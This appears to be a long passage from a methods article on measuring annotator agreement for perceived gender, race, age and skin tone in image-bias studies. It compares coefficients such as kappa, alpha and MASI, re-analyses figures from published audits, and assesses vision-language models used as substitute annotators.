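Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, introduced MASI for language data. MASI counts leaving out a race as a smaller disagreement than ticking a different one, which seems reasonable if annotators vary in how many boxes they bother to tick. The multipliers are a convention, though, and software may round them. According to documentation on MetaCPAN, a site for Perl software, the Python toolkit NLTK does so, which would turn the 1/3 above into 0.335.

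None of the four scores is corrected for chance, but researchers can correct for it by using 1 minus the score as the distance in alpha. Jaccard is also undefined when both annotators leave every box blank, because it becomes zero divided by zero. A form should therefore offer "unclear" as a separate answer that annotators can't combine with a race.

If one annotator ticks only Black and another ticks only Latino on a form with seven races, their answers have nothing in common. Hamming agreement is still 5/7, or 71%, because both left the same five boxes unticked. Adding 13 races that nobody ticks would raise the score to 18/20, or 90%. Menzner and Leidner compare this to a drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck. Viewers may disagree about which it shows, but they all agree that it shows no other animal, so a longer list of animals raises their agreement.

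In their worked example, three annotators mark types of bias in four news sentences, using only 11 of the 31 available types. Removing the unused types lowers Hamming agreement from 0.914 to 0.758 and AC1 from 0.903 to 0.646. The coefficient that estimates chance agreement from pooled label shares stays at 0.232, just as an unused "non-binary" option left Fleiss' kappa unchanged for the 100 portraits.

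### One coefficient for several labels

Moons and Vandervieren generalise Fleiss' kappa to forms with several answers by treating each category as a separate yes-or-no question. For category c, they calculate observed agreement Aₒ,c and expected agreement Aₑ,c, and then combine the categories:

κ = Σ_c (Aₒ,c − Aₑ,c) / Σ_c (1 − Aₑ,c)

Two annotators agree about "Latino" if both tick it or both leave it unticked. If every annotator must choose exactly one category, the formula gives ordinary Fleiss' kappa. Researchers can multiply each category's terms by a weight if some categories matter more.

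For complete data without weights or a hierarchy, Menzner and Leidner's pooled coefficient is the same formula. They prove that it equals a weighted average of the kappas for the separate labels. The proof is short. By definition, a label's own kappa multiplied by 1 − Aₑ,c is Aₒ,c − Aₑ,c, so:

κ = Σ_c (1 − Aₑ,c) κ_c / Σ_c (1 − Aₑ,c)

The weight 1 − Aₑ,c equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers in which annotators chose the label. The 100 portraits make a convenient check:

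| Label | Share of answers | Kappa for this label | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 68.7% | 0.768 | 46.6% |
| Woman | 25.0% | 0.822 | 40.6% |
| Unclear | 6.3% | 0.157 | 12.8% |

The weighted average is 0.711, the Fleiss' kappa for the full data.

These weights can hide poor agreement about a small group. Suppose annotators tick "White" in half of their answers, with a kappa of 0.80, and "Middle Eastern" in 2%, with a kappa of 0.20. The combined kappa is 0.76, because "White" has almost 13 times the weight. The small group may matter most in a bias study, so the study should report each category's kappa next to the combined one.

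Moons and Vandervieren also cover hierarchical forms, in which some boxes appear only after an earlier choice. Suppose annotators can choose "East Asian" only after ticking "Asian". If two of three annotators tick "Asian" for a portrait, only those two count towards agreement on "East Asian". The third never had the option, so her missing tick doesn't count as a "no". The formula also gives less weight to subcategories that annotators could choose less often. Otherwise, a subcategory available for only one portrait, to two annotators who disagreed, could count almost as much as a main category.

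Moons and Vandervieren note that a category every annotator ticks for every item contributes nothing to their measure, even though agreement on it is perfect. They offer a correction that sets the category's expected agreement to 0, which raises kappa from −0.333 to 0.733 in one of their examples. The uncorrected version seems better for perceived race, because if everyone ticks "White" for every portrait, the sample can't show whether the annotators would recognise someone who isn't White. Moons and Vandervieren also allow the correction for unused categories in some contexts, but applying it to unused race categories would let a longer list of races raise kappa again.

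Both versions treat each box as independent of the others. When labels exclude or depend on one another, Menzner and Leidner advise against this and recommend either alpha with a distance designed for the task or a statistical model of how annotators answer.

### Choosing a distance before collecting labels

The distance between two answers should reflect how much the study's result would change if one replaced the other. If the result is the average skin tone in a set of portraits, an error of two steps moves it twice as far as an error of one, so linear weights fit. If the result is the share of people in the darker group, only errors that cross the boundary between the two groups matter, and plain kappa on those groups is enough. If the study uses only the order of the tones, Krippendorff's ordinal distance avoids assuming that the steps are equal.

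When annotators can tick several races, the unweighted version of Moons and Vandervieren's coefficient suits a study that counts each race separately, because a wrong tick changes only that race's count, whatever else the annotator ticked. Jaccard or MASI suits a study of how much the full sets of ticked races overlap, and exact match suits a study that compares specific combinations, such as people labelled both Black and Latino.

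Before anyone labels an image, the team should write down which distance and main coefficient it will use, the full list of categories, the length of the scale and the treatment of "unclear". If it chooses the distance after the labels are in, it can choose among results of 0.333, 0.818 and 0.964 for the ten portraits.

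## Agreement reported for perceived gender, age, race and skin tone

Annotators nearly always agree about perceived gender, with studies published since 2023 reporting kappas between 0.82 and 1.00. Published values range from 0.41 to 0.92 for race and from 0.38 to 1.00 for age. Much of this variation comes from which pictures the researchers chose and which answers they allowed.

Several of the values in the table come from studies of image generators. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for making generated people more diverse, and two annotators from the researchers' lab labelled a sample of the results. *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues, 2025) tested another such method on portraits of nurses, firefighters and CEOs. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) compared five generators,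 including DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4, on five occupations. The table also includes values for the synthetic faces of *SynPAIN* and for two collections of web photographs: the LAION-400M sample that Girrbach and colleagues used to check their classifier, and PHASE, the crowdsourced dataset of Garcia and colleagues.

| Study | Material | Annotators | Answer options | Abstentions | Coefficient | Value |
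|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaintseva and colleagues | 400 generated portraits, half of them debiased | 2 from the lab | 2 genders, 5 races | "Uncertain" allowed, apparently left out of the calculation | Cohen's kappa, per generator | Gender 0.98 and 1.00, race 0.71 and 0.73 |
| Girrbach and colleagues | 648 web images, stratified by classifier label | 2 | 7 races | "Unclear" offered | Cohen's kappa | Race 0.654 |
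| Raza and colleagues | About 500 generated images | 4 with domain expertise | 2 genders, 3 races (more in the appendix) | "Ambiguous" and "other/unknown" in the appendix only | Fleiss' kappa | Gender 0.82, race 0.74 |
| *SynPAIN* | Generated frontal faces with prompted identities | 2 | 2 genders, 5 races, 2 age groups | None described | Fleiss' kappa | Gender 1.00, race 0.92, age 1.00 |
| Kupssinskü and colleagues | 1,200 generated portraits, half of them debiased | 2 | 2 genders, 4 ethnicities, 3 age groups | Not offered | Observed agreement only | 50% to 99% |
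| Garcia and colleagues | 26,514 people in web photographs | 3 crowdworkers per person | 2 genders, 8 ethnicities, 5 age groups | "Unsure" counted as a category | Fleiss' kappa | Gender 0.89, ethnicity 0.41, age 0.44 |

### Two sets of web photographs

Girrbach and colleagues trained their race classifier on images that three vision-language models had all labelled the same way. The classifier matched the models' label on 87.4% of held-out images of that kind. This test was easy because it excluded images on which the three models disagreed. In a harder test, two people both labelled the same 648 images, drawn from across the classifier's own gender and race labels. Cohen's kappa for race/ethnicity was 0.654 between the two people and averaged 0.638 between a person and the classifier.

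The annotators disagreed most often about whether someone was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and whether someone was East Asian or Southeast Asian. They also tended to disagree about whether someone was Black or Latino, and Middle Eastern or South Asian. The classifier disagreed with the annotators over similar categories. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the pattern to cultural or geographic closeness and to the skin tones associated with each group, and they conclude that perceived race is "to a substantial degree subjective".

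The classifier and the annotators disagreed on gender only where one of them had chosen "unclear" or "mixed", never on male versus female. For example, the classifier sometimes inferred a gender from the clothing of a person who was mostly hidden. Girrbach and colleagues had already removed every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size the kappa between automatic and human gender labels fell under 0.8.

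In PHASE, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, labelled each person. They saw only the cropped figure when labelling gender, age, skin tone and ethnicity, so that the setting couldn't influence their answers. Of the 84 workers, 74% were from the United States and 20% from India. Garcia and colleagues suspect that these similar backgrounds raised agreement on ethnicity, and they released the workers' anonymised details so that others can look for such effects. They describe their lowest kappas, such as 0.24 for skin tone, as well above chance, which they give as "κ < 0", although chance agreement is a kappa of 0.

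Girrbach and colleagues say their kappa of 0.654 is higher than PHASE's 0.41 because they chose images by classifier label. A rough calculation supports this explanation. In PHASE, all three workers agreed on ethnicity for 50.9% of people, and at least two agreed for 90.1%. If every person had three labels, about 64% of pairs matched. But 62.5% of the people had "White" as their majority label, so the agreement expected by chance was already about 39%. In the LAION sample used by Girrbach and colleagues, chance agreement was only 12.5% if the annotators used the seven races and "unclear" about equally. A kappa of 0.654 then means that about 70% of pairs matched, which is close to PHASE's 64%.

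So a gap of 0.24 in kappa may correspond to only six percentage points of observed agreement. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient, which ignores the category shares, would be about 0.60 for PHASE and 0.65 for LAION. PHASE's workers might have scored below 0.60 on an evenly mixed sample, because it would contain more people from the groups that annotators confuse.

### Faces generated to be easy to label

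*SynPAIN*'s near-perfect values depend on how its makers produced the faces. They prompted a commercial generator, Ideogram 2.0, for portraits of people of a stated age, gender and nationality, without hats, glasses, headwear, hands or profile views. They then inspected the images and removed any that didn't follow the prompt. The ages were either 20 to 35 or 75 to 93, so a kappa of 1.00 for age means that two people could distinguish faces at least 40 years apart in age. PHASE's workers had to choose from categories that included "young adult" (15 to 29) and "adult" (30 to 64), and anyone who looks about 30 could be either.

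The two annotators chose the prompted race for 93.0% and 90.5% of faces. With five groups of nearly equal size, their kappa of 0.92 for race means that they agreed with each other on about 94% of faces. They must therefore have agreed on a race *other* than the prompted one for roughly 3% to 5% of faces. For those faces, the annotators' labels were probably a better guide to perceived race than the prompt was.

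Filtering the items can also make a reliability figure meaningless. For *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026), three annotators labelled the perceived gender of people in generated images. If any annotator answered "unsure" or the three disagreed, the researchers generated a new image, repeating this until all three agreed. Agreement on the final images is therefore 100%, however often the annotators disagreed about earlier ones. The number of discarded images would be more useful. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) uses a milder filter. Its annotators first judged whether a video showed a recognisable person and answered questions about gender and race only if it did.

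Generated faces aren't always easy to label. In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), a study of OpenAI's Sora 2, kappa was 1.00 for gender but only 0.53 for race and 0.38 for age. A prompt that names one clear identity helps annotators, as does checking that the generator followed it.

### What stereotyped prompts do to the figures

Kupssinskü and colleagues asked a generator for "the face of a nurse", a firefighter or a CEO, because they expected the results to be skewed. They report only observed agreement, but they also give the share of labels in each category, which is enough to calculate Scott's pi:

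| Portraits and label | Version | Observed agreement | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses, gender | Original | 99.0% | about 0 |
| Nurses, gender | Debiased | 92.0% | 0.64 |
| Firefighters, ethnicity | Original | 96.0% | 0.81 |
| Firefighters, ethnicity | Debiased | 74.4% | 0.57 |
| CEOs, age | Original | 49.7% | about 0 |
| CEOs, age | Debiased | 82.5% | 0.21 |

Kupssinskü and colleagues notice that agreement on gender and ethnicity fell after debiasing, and suspect that their method produced faces with mixed features that are harder to label. This seems right for the firefighters, since pi fell too. The nurses are a different case, because only 2 of the 400 labels in the original set were "male" and the annotators disagreed about both portraits, so those labels give no evidence that they could agree on a male nurse. In the debiased set, 87% of labels were "male", so the annotators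 had both genders to tell apart, and they did so fairly well.

Pi is also about 0 for the CEOs, but this is because the annotators disagreed on half the portraits, not because the sample was skewed. A chi-squared test shows that they used the age groups at very different rates. One annotator evidently called many faces elderly that the other called middle-aged. Cohen's kappa accounts for such differences and would be higher than pi, perhaps 0.2. Defining "elderly" in the instructions might have prevented much of the disagreement.

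Mixing stereotyped images with debiased ones raises kappa by lowering the agreement expected by chance. For SDXL, one of the two generators Gaintseva and colleagues used, 68% of the race labels that annotators gave the original portraits were "White", against 16% for the debiased ones. They calculated kappa on both sets together, which gives an expected agreement of only 26%. With an observed agreement of 78.7%, kappa was 0.71. If the annotators had agreed just as often on the original portraits alone, it would have been 0.57.

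Raza and colleagues pooled their images similarly. With plain prompts, annotators labelled the people in DALL-E 3's images Asian 84% of the time and those in FLUX's images White 76% of the time. Across all five generators, with both plain prompts and prompts that asked for diversity, the labels average about 40% Asian, 35% White and 24% Black. The published kappa of 0.74 was calculated on that mixture. A team that audits one generator with plain prompts should expect a lower kappa, even if its annotators are equally careful.

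### Which categories are on the form

A longer list of races gives annotators more ways to disagree, but the choice of races matters more than the number. The confusions that Girrbach and colleagues found mostly involve Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian people. *SynPAIN* has no Latino or Southeast Asian category, which rules out several of those confusions. The four categories of Kupssinskü and colleagues (Black, White, Asian and Indian) rule out nearly all of them. Gaintseva and colleagues kept "Latino", and PHASE's workers could choose any of the three often-confused categories or "other".

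Raza and colleagues don't make clear which list of labels their kappas refer to. In their main text, they describe two genders and three races, with at least two annotators reviewing each image and settling disagreements by discussion. Annotators also labelled rarer races, but the totals exclude these. In the appendix, they list "ambiguous" as a gender option and give seven options for race, including "other/unknown", and they describe all four annotators labelling the whole dataset before any discussion. Both parts give the same kappas. A kappa of 0.74 for race would be impressive with seven options, but much less so with three, after removing everyone who looked Latino or Middle Eastern.

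Better annotators don't clearly explain the higher values. PHASE used crowdworkers, unlike most of the other studies, but they reached 0.89 on gender, compared with 0.82 for Raza and colleagues' four experts. Those experts were chosen to differ in gender and ethnicity, which may have lowered their agreement but made it a better guide to how a varied public would see the images. None of the studies in the table gave the same images to both crowdworkers and trained annotators, so the effect of training is unknown.

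### Why the values can't be ranked

Chance-corrected agreement on race was highest for *SynPAIN*, at 0.92, compared with 0.81 for the original firefighters. Observed agreement was slightly higher for the firefighters, at 96% compared with about 94%. Nearly nine in ten labels for the firefighters were "White", so annotators would often have agreed by chance, which lowers the corrected score.

Small samples blur the order further. A rough standard error for kappa, treating expected agreement as fixed, is:

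standard error ≈ √[Aₒ(1 − Aₒ) / N] / (1 − Aₑ)

where N is the number of items. For Gaintseva and colleagues' SDXL portraits, with N at about 100, this gives 0.056, so a 95% interval around 0.71 runs from about 0.60 to 0.82. The interval for the LAION sample runs from about 0.61 to 0.69, entirely inside it. The difference between 0.71 and 0.73 for the two generators therefore means nothing. These intervals also cover only the choice of images. With two annotators, a different pair could move the value by an amount that neither study can estimate.

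The values for gender are a more useful guide than those for race and age, because they are high under very different conditions. PHASE's 0.89 was measured on ordinary web photographs, with "unsure" counted as a disagreement with any other answer. When people are clearly visible and the form offers two genders, most annotators will give the same answer. Agreement on race and age has no typical value, so a team has to measure it on its own images.

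### Vision-language models in place of annotators

Many recent studies use people only to check a model, which then labels everything else. Gaintseva and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images. They gave it the same categories as their annotators, including "uncertain", and call it a "defensible cheap proxy" because it agreed with each annotator at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Kupssinskü and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with two people, and their results are less consistent:

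| Study | Label | Both people | GPT-4o and first person | GPT-4o and second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaintseva and colleagues | Race, SDXL portraits | 78.7% | 95.1% | 82.7% |
| Gaintseva and colleagues | Race, SANA-1.5 portraits | 80.0% | 95.3% | 85.9% |
| Kupssinskü and colleagues | Gender, debiased nurses | 92.0% | 96.5% | 90.5% |
| Kupssinskü and colleagues | Ethnicity, debiased firefighters | 74.4% | 62.8% | 59.3% |
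| Kupssinskü and colleagues | Age, original CEOs | 49.7% | 23.8% | 67.2% |

GPT-4o matched the first annotator's race labels for 95% of the portraits, but the two annotators disagreed with each other on about a fifth of them. Two annotators are too few to show which of them is closer to how most observers would label the portraits. The same problem is more obvious for the CEOs. A team that had hired only the first annotator would have rejected GPT-4o as a judge of age, while a team with only the second might have accepted it.

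Kupssinskü and colleagues rely partly on chi-squared tests, which often found no significant difference between GPT-4o and a human annotator. These tests compare how many portraits each labelled "male" or "female", not whether they gave the same portrait the same label. For the debiased nurses, GPT-4o and the first annotator disagreed on 3.5% of the portraits, but the disagreements mostly cancelled out, so their totals were almost identical (p = 1.000). Similar totals are enough for estimating the share of women, but not for identifying which portraits show women. A non-significant result also isn't evidence that there is no difference, especially with 200 portraits.

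Image models sometimes abstain more often than people do, whereas the language models that judged medical answers hardly ever abstained. Girrbach and colleagues' classifier chose "unclear" more often than their annotators did, which the researchers prefer to having it overgeneralise. Gaintseva and colleagues had GPT-4o label race in about 1,600 portraits from each image generator. It seems to have answered "uncertain" for about a fifth of them, and the researchers dropped those portraits from the comparison with other classifiers. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), a program judged whether each generated image showed a man. It agreed with a human rater on 135 of 140 images (kappa 0.92). The disagreements typically involved ambiguous cues such as a hidden face, where the human was more willing to infer a gender.

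Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, automated the whole audit. They fine-tuned a vision-language model on 195,028 labelled faces and tested it on 1,000 generated images, with reference labels from ten trained annotators of varied backgrounds. The model matched those labels for 100% of images on sex, 98.6% on race and 95.2% on age. Because the annotators had cross-checked one another's work, the reference contains one agreed label per image and doesn't record how often they disagreed. Luo and colleagues write that the model surpasses "human-level consensus in ambiguous cases", but they report no human agreement figure for comparison. During the audit, the software queries the model again if it returns "unknown" and discards the image if this keeps happening, so the discarded images probably include the faces people would disagree about most.

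Agreement between models is even weaker evidence. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, ran three automatic classifiers on 1,832 generated faces and found an alpha of 0.94 for both race and gender. Every prompt specified a race and gender, and the researchers left out Latino and Middle Eastern because classifiers confuse them with other groups. When a classifier chose one of those anyway, they counted it as an abstention. DeepFace, which Gupta and Brown used for their audit, was the weakest of the three, matching the prompt on gender for 92.7% of faces, while the other two exceeded 99%.

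Three of these studies used CLIP, an image–text model, to label race, and its agreement with the reference labels varied widely. It matched the prompted race for 95.3% of Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's faces. On Luo and colleagues' images, which also had four racial categories, it matched the human labels 71.4% of the time. On Gaintseva and colleagues' portraits from occupation prompts, where the categories included "Latino", it matched a human annotator only 48% to 55% of the time and often labelled White people as Latino or Asian. The three teams may have used different versions of CLIP or worded its labels differently, but the results still show that high agreement on one set of images is weak evidence that CLIP will label another set accurately.

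## What low agreement can and cannot show

The crowdworkers who labelled PHASE had a kappa of 0.41 for ethnicity. They may have rushed, seen the faces poorly, had to choose between overlapping categories, or come from groups that see race differently. Or the sample may have contained so many White people that this lowered kappa. A low coefficient can have one or more of these causes, and a team can often tell them apart with one more table or a few more labels.

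| Cause | Check | Sign of this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Careless work | Show annotators some images a second time | Annotators contradict their own earlier answers, even on easy faces |
| Images without cues | Count disagreements for each image | New annotators disagree about the same images |
| Categories that overlap or don't fit | Tabulate which labels annotators confuse | Most disagreements involve a few pairs of categories |
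| Annotator groups that see differently | Compare agreement within and between groups | Annotators agree more often with their own group |
| Skewed sample | Look at the category shares | Observed agreement is high and one category has most of the labels |

The category shares should come first, because they need no new labels and a skewed sample can lower kappa without any other problem.

### Retests, repeated splits and confusion tables

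*Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* reports a retest in which three annotators each rated photographs of the forehead and both cheeks of 90 hospital patients three times, in random order. On the Monk scale, each annotator's ratings were consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha between 0.88 and 0.93. This statistic measures how strongly repeated ratings correlate. Krippendorff's alpha between the three annotators was only 0.41. Cronbach's alpha describes the reliability of an average of several ratings, so two single ratings by one person would match less well. Even so, careless work is unlikely to be the main cause of the low agreement between annotators. Weighted kappa was much lower for the two pairs that included the third annotator, who probably used the scale differently.

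A team can't use a retest to find an annotator who answers "man" for every portrait, because her answers will be the same both times. The team would have to mix in some faces of each gender that are easy to label.

Counting disagreements per image adds little information when each image has only three labels. If all three annotators name a gender, they either agree or split two to one, so the number of split portraits is equivalent to observed agreement. The annotators were unanimous on 81 of the 100 invented portraits. The other 19 faces may be hard to read, but accidental errors could also explain the splits. If each annotator had made such errors on a random 7% of the portraits, all three would have agreed on about 80. The team could distinguish these explanations by sending the 19 portraits to three new annotators. If the splits came from accidental errors, new annotators with the same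 error rate should be unanimous on about 15 of the 19. If the faces are hard to read, the new annotators will split on many more than the remaining four.

A confusion table can show that low agreement comes from the boundaries between categories. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) is a dataset of photographs labelled with the ten Monk tones. Independent annotators labelled a check sample of 1,000 people, 100 for each tone. They chose the same tone 38.8% of the time and were within one tone 88% of the time, so about four fifths of their disagreements were between neighbouring tones. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.935, but plain kappa would have been about 0.32 if the annotators used the ten tones equally often. The annotators could tell light skin from dark very reliably, but they could not reliably separate neighbouring tones such as 4 and 5.

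When categories overlap, annotators tend to confuse the same few, as Girrbach and colleagues found with White, Latino and Middle Eastern. If the form has no suitable category, annotators may choose several different labels or answer "unclear". Blurry images can produce the same pattern in a confusion table, so the form needs a "none of these fits" option to separate the two causes.

### Two cities that each agree perfectly

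Suppose a team hires two annotators in city A and two in city B to label 20 portraits as White or Latino.

| Portraits | Both annotators in city A | Both annotators in city B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | White | White |
| 4 | Latino | Latino |
| 12 | Latino | White |

Kappa is 1 within each city. If the team pools the four annotators, all six pairs agree on eight portraits, but only two of the six pairs agree on the other twelve:

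Aₒ = (8 + 12 × 1/3) / 20 = 0.60

Half of all the labels are "White", so expected agreement is 0.50 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.20. To compare the cities with each other, the team can pair each annotator in A with each in B. These pairs match on 40% of the portraits. City A uses "White" for 20% and city B for 80%, so:

Aₑ = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

κ = (0.40 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.12

Four careless annotators could also have produced the pooled kappa of 0.20, but then two annotators from the same city would have agreed no more often than two from different cities.

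If the team had hired annotators only in city A, it would have reported that 80% of the portraits show Latino people. Hiring only in city B would have given 20%. Agreement would have been perfect in either case, so a high coefficient from one pool of annotators is weak evidence of how another pool would label the same faces.

Wong and colleagues describe a milder real case in *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021), which uses 4 million judgements of facial expressions. Annotators within each of two cities agreed about which faces showed contentment, but the two groups did not agree with each other. Wong and colleagues call a kappa calculated between two pools, like the 0.12 above, cross-replication reliability.

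### Two experiments on skin tone

Researchers often treat skin tone as more objective than race, and two experiments published in 2023 tested how stable skin-tone labels are. *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) first reviewed 50 computer vision papers that used such labels. Only 9 described the labelling process, analysed its uncertainty and gave the distribution of tones.

Barrett and colleagues then had 165 people in the United States rate skin tone on a continuous scale. Each participant labelled six images and marked a lower and an upper limit for each one. This gave the researchers two separate measures: how far the limits varied between people (agreement) and how wide each person's own range was (uncertainty). They varied three things, which made eight versions of the task:

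- The colour swatches under the scale came from either the six-point Fitzpatrick scale or the ten-point Monk scale.
- The scale ran from light to dark or from dark to light.
- The images were either portraits or medical photographs of skin conditions, which showed no face or only part of one.

Only the type of image significantly affected agreement, which was higher for portraits (p = 0.0015 for the lower limit and 0.0029 for the upper). The order of the scale affected people's own uncertainty, with generally narrower ranges when the scale began with dark tones (p = 0.029). That result is weaker evidence because the researchers tested several effects at once. The choice between Fitzpatrick and Monk had no detectable effect on agreement, but it did affect uncertainty about portraits.

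Higher agreement on portraits doesn't necessarily mean better labels. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a visible face lets annotators draw on the person's apparent race. If they do, they may agree because they share an idea of how dark a Black or Latino person's skin usually is. The medical images also differed from the portraits in other ways, and some participants found them unsettling.

Annotators' own skin tone had no detectable effect on their ratings or their uncertainty, but the sample was poorly suited to detecting one because 78% of participants were White and few reported dark skin. Haliburton, Ghebremedhin and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning*, avoided this imbalance by recruiting 98 people in equal numbers from seven ethnic groups. Each participant rated 14 portraits for income, warmth, competence and similar traits,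 and the ratings depended on the ethnicity of both the participant and the person pictured. Guessing someone's income differs from matching skin to a swatch, so this is only indirect evidence about identity labels.

In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) studied differences between countries. The researchers, who included Ellis Monk, the sociologist who created the Monk scale, photographed 19 people in good and poor lighting. Their skin tones spanned the scale, and Monk approved a reference tone for each person.

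In a small first study, five professional photographers in India and five in the United States labelled the well-lit images, and the poorly lit ones about a week later. The two groups' labels differed significantly on three images. For one person pictured, the Indian photographers mostly chose tones 3 to 5 and the Americans tones 5 to 7. Three significant results are not many, since about two in 36 tests could be significant by chance.

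The main study gives much stronger evidence. Trained annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana labelled all 1,515 images of the 19 people, with five annotators per country for each image. Schumann and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the people pictured. It was between 0.86 and 0.94 within every country, but ratings still differed significantly between countries. Ratings also differed between countries on 86,809 faces from Open Images, where agreement within countries was between 0.875 and 0.91. A team with annotators from only one of these countries would have found excellent agreement and could not have detected the difference.

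With so many labels, even a small difference would be statistically significant, but the practical effect seems modest. The median label from all five countries was within one tone of Monk's own label for 18 of the 19 people. That is close enough to separate light from dark skin, but not to compare neighbouring tones. Schumann and colleagues recommend at least two annotators in each of five regions, especially for difficult images. The usual practice is three annotators in total.

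Later studies found that the choice of scale sometimes affects agreement. In the study of hospital patients, alpha was the same on the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales, which fits the result of Barrett and colleagues. But *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* found much higher agreement with the Monk scale than with Pantone's skin-tone guide, which has 15 levels of pigment and a separate set of undertones. Weighted kappa was 0.75 for Monk's tones, 0.45 for Pantone's pigment levels and 0.37 for its undertones.

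*Skin Tone in the Wild* used a ten-page protocol that forbade annotators to infer skin tone from race. The paper's high alpha can't show how much the protocol helped, because an even spread of skin tones also raises alpha.

The hospital study also compared the annotators' labels with the patients' own, which the patients had chosen from a printed scale without a mirror. Annotators tended to choose tones nearer the middle of the scale than the patients did. If all annotators avoid the extremes, they will agree with each other more often, but their labels will be no closer to how the patients see themselves.

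### Fixed thresholds and comparison with replications

Many papers interpret a coefficient using the scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Agreement counts as "almost perfect" if kappa is above 0.80, "substantial" above 0.60, "moderate" above 0.40, "fair" above 0.20, "slight" from 0 to 0.20, and "poor" below 0.

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis. Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter. He advises researchers to rely on a variable only if alpha is at least 0.800, and to draw only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.800. These numbers go back to a 1969 study of television violence, in which he and his co-authors adopted similar limits as a policy for their own variables. Neither set of numbers comes from a calculation of how far disagreement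 would distort a study's results.

One objection to verbal labels for kappa is that work of the same quality can earn different ones. For *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), two trained annotators judged whether texts were relevant to topics such as age and skin tone. They agreed on 93.4% of the texts for skin tone and 90.6% for age, but kappa was lower for skin tone (0.725, "substantial") than for age (0.812, "almost perfect"). These figures imply that the annotators would have agreed by chance on 76% of the skin-tone texts but only 50% of the age texts.

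The lowest kappa in *ISAAC* was 0.690, for body weight, with 89.6% observed agreement. The paper attributes it to the two annotators using the category at different rates. Skew explains most of the gap, though, because it raised expected agreement to about 66%. If expected agreement had been 50%, as it was for age, the same observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.79.

Whether agreement is high enough also depends on how the team counts "unclear" answers. For the 100 portraits, alpha is 0.712 if "unclear" counts as a category, which allows only tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule. If "unclear" counts as a missing label, alpha is 0.891, which meets his full standard.

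A team has good reason to set a minimum level of agreement before labelling begins, for a named coefficient and a particular use. Nearly every low value has a plausible excuse, so researchers who can interpret each coefficient as they like will usually find a reason to keep their data. But if alpha is close to 0 on a balanced sample, the labels carry almost no information that other annotators would reproduce, whatever the excuse. This argument for a minimum doesn't justify calling a kappa of 0.65 "substantial" in every study.

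Wong and colleagues propose replicating the task with a second pool of annotators, then comparing agreement within each pool and between the two. If a team gets a kappa of 0.41 for ethnicity and a careful repeat on the same images also gets 0.41, the low value probably comes from the images or the categories. If the repeat gets 0.65, the first round had a problem that the team can fix.

A replication costs about as much as the original labelling, although a team could repeat only a sample. Replication shows what level of agreement is normal for a task, which may still be too low for the conclusion the researchers want to draw. It is therefore a better guide to why agreement is low than a fixed scale is, but it can't replace a minimum level of agreement set for the intended use.

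### Which labels the Sora 2 study kept

*Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* shows how hard it is to apply a threshold consistently. The researchers generated 100 videos with the one-word prompt "Depression", half through OpenAI's Sora app and half through its developer interface. Two of them independently labelled every video. They used the first coder's labels for the results and the second coder's to check reliability. Their codebook included a plan to exclude "insufficiently reliable fields" but no minimum kappa.

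| Label | Kappa | Observed agreement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.00 | 100% | Kept |
| Race/ethnicity | 0.53 | 68% | Excluded |
| Facial expression | 0.49 | Not given | Excluded |
| Age | 0.38 | 89% | Kept |
| Hoodies | 0.29 | Not given | Kept |
| Rain | 0.23 | Not given | Kept |
| Apparent socioeconomic status | 0.20 | 56% | Excluded |

The researchers attribute the low kappa for age to restricted range, since the first coder labelled 88% of the figures as aged 20 to 30. Expected agreement is about 82% for age but only 32% for race, so the skewed sample largely explains the low kappa for age but can't explain the one for race.

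The abstract's claim that the figures were "predominantly young adults (88% aged 20-30)" is safe. The coders disagreed on the age of 11% of the figures, so the second coder must have put between 77% and 99% of them in that age group. The labels for other ages are much less reliable. The published numbers imply that the second coder agreed with at most about a third of them, so the study couldn't show, for instance, whether the app produced more teenagers than the developer interface did.

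Keeping age and excluding race was reasonable, but not on the basis of kappa, because a minimum kappa that excluded race would have excluded age too. A minimum for observed agreement would explain both decisions. It would also explain why the researchers kept the label for scenes set at a window, which had the same kappa as race (0.53) but 90% observed agreement.

The decisions about objects are harder to defend. The abstract reports 194 hoodies and 83 instances of rain. The researchers attribute the low kappas to the first coder tagging common objects more exhaustively than the second. If so, the totals depend on which coder's labels they used. The "hoodies" category also included sweaters and T-shirts, so 194 would not be a count of hoodies even if the coders had agreed perfectly. The researchers could have reported both coders' totals, or the number of videos in which both saw the object.

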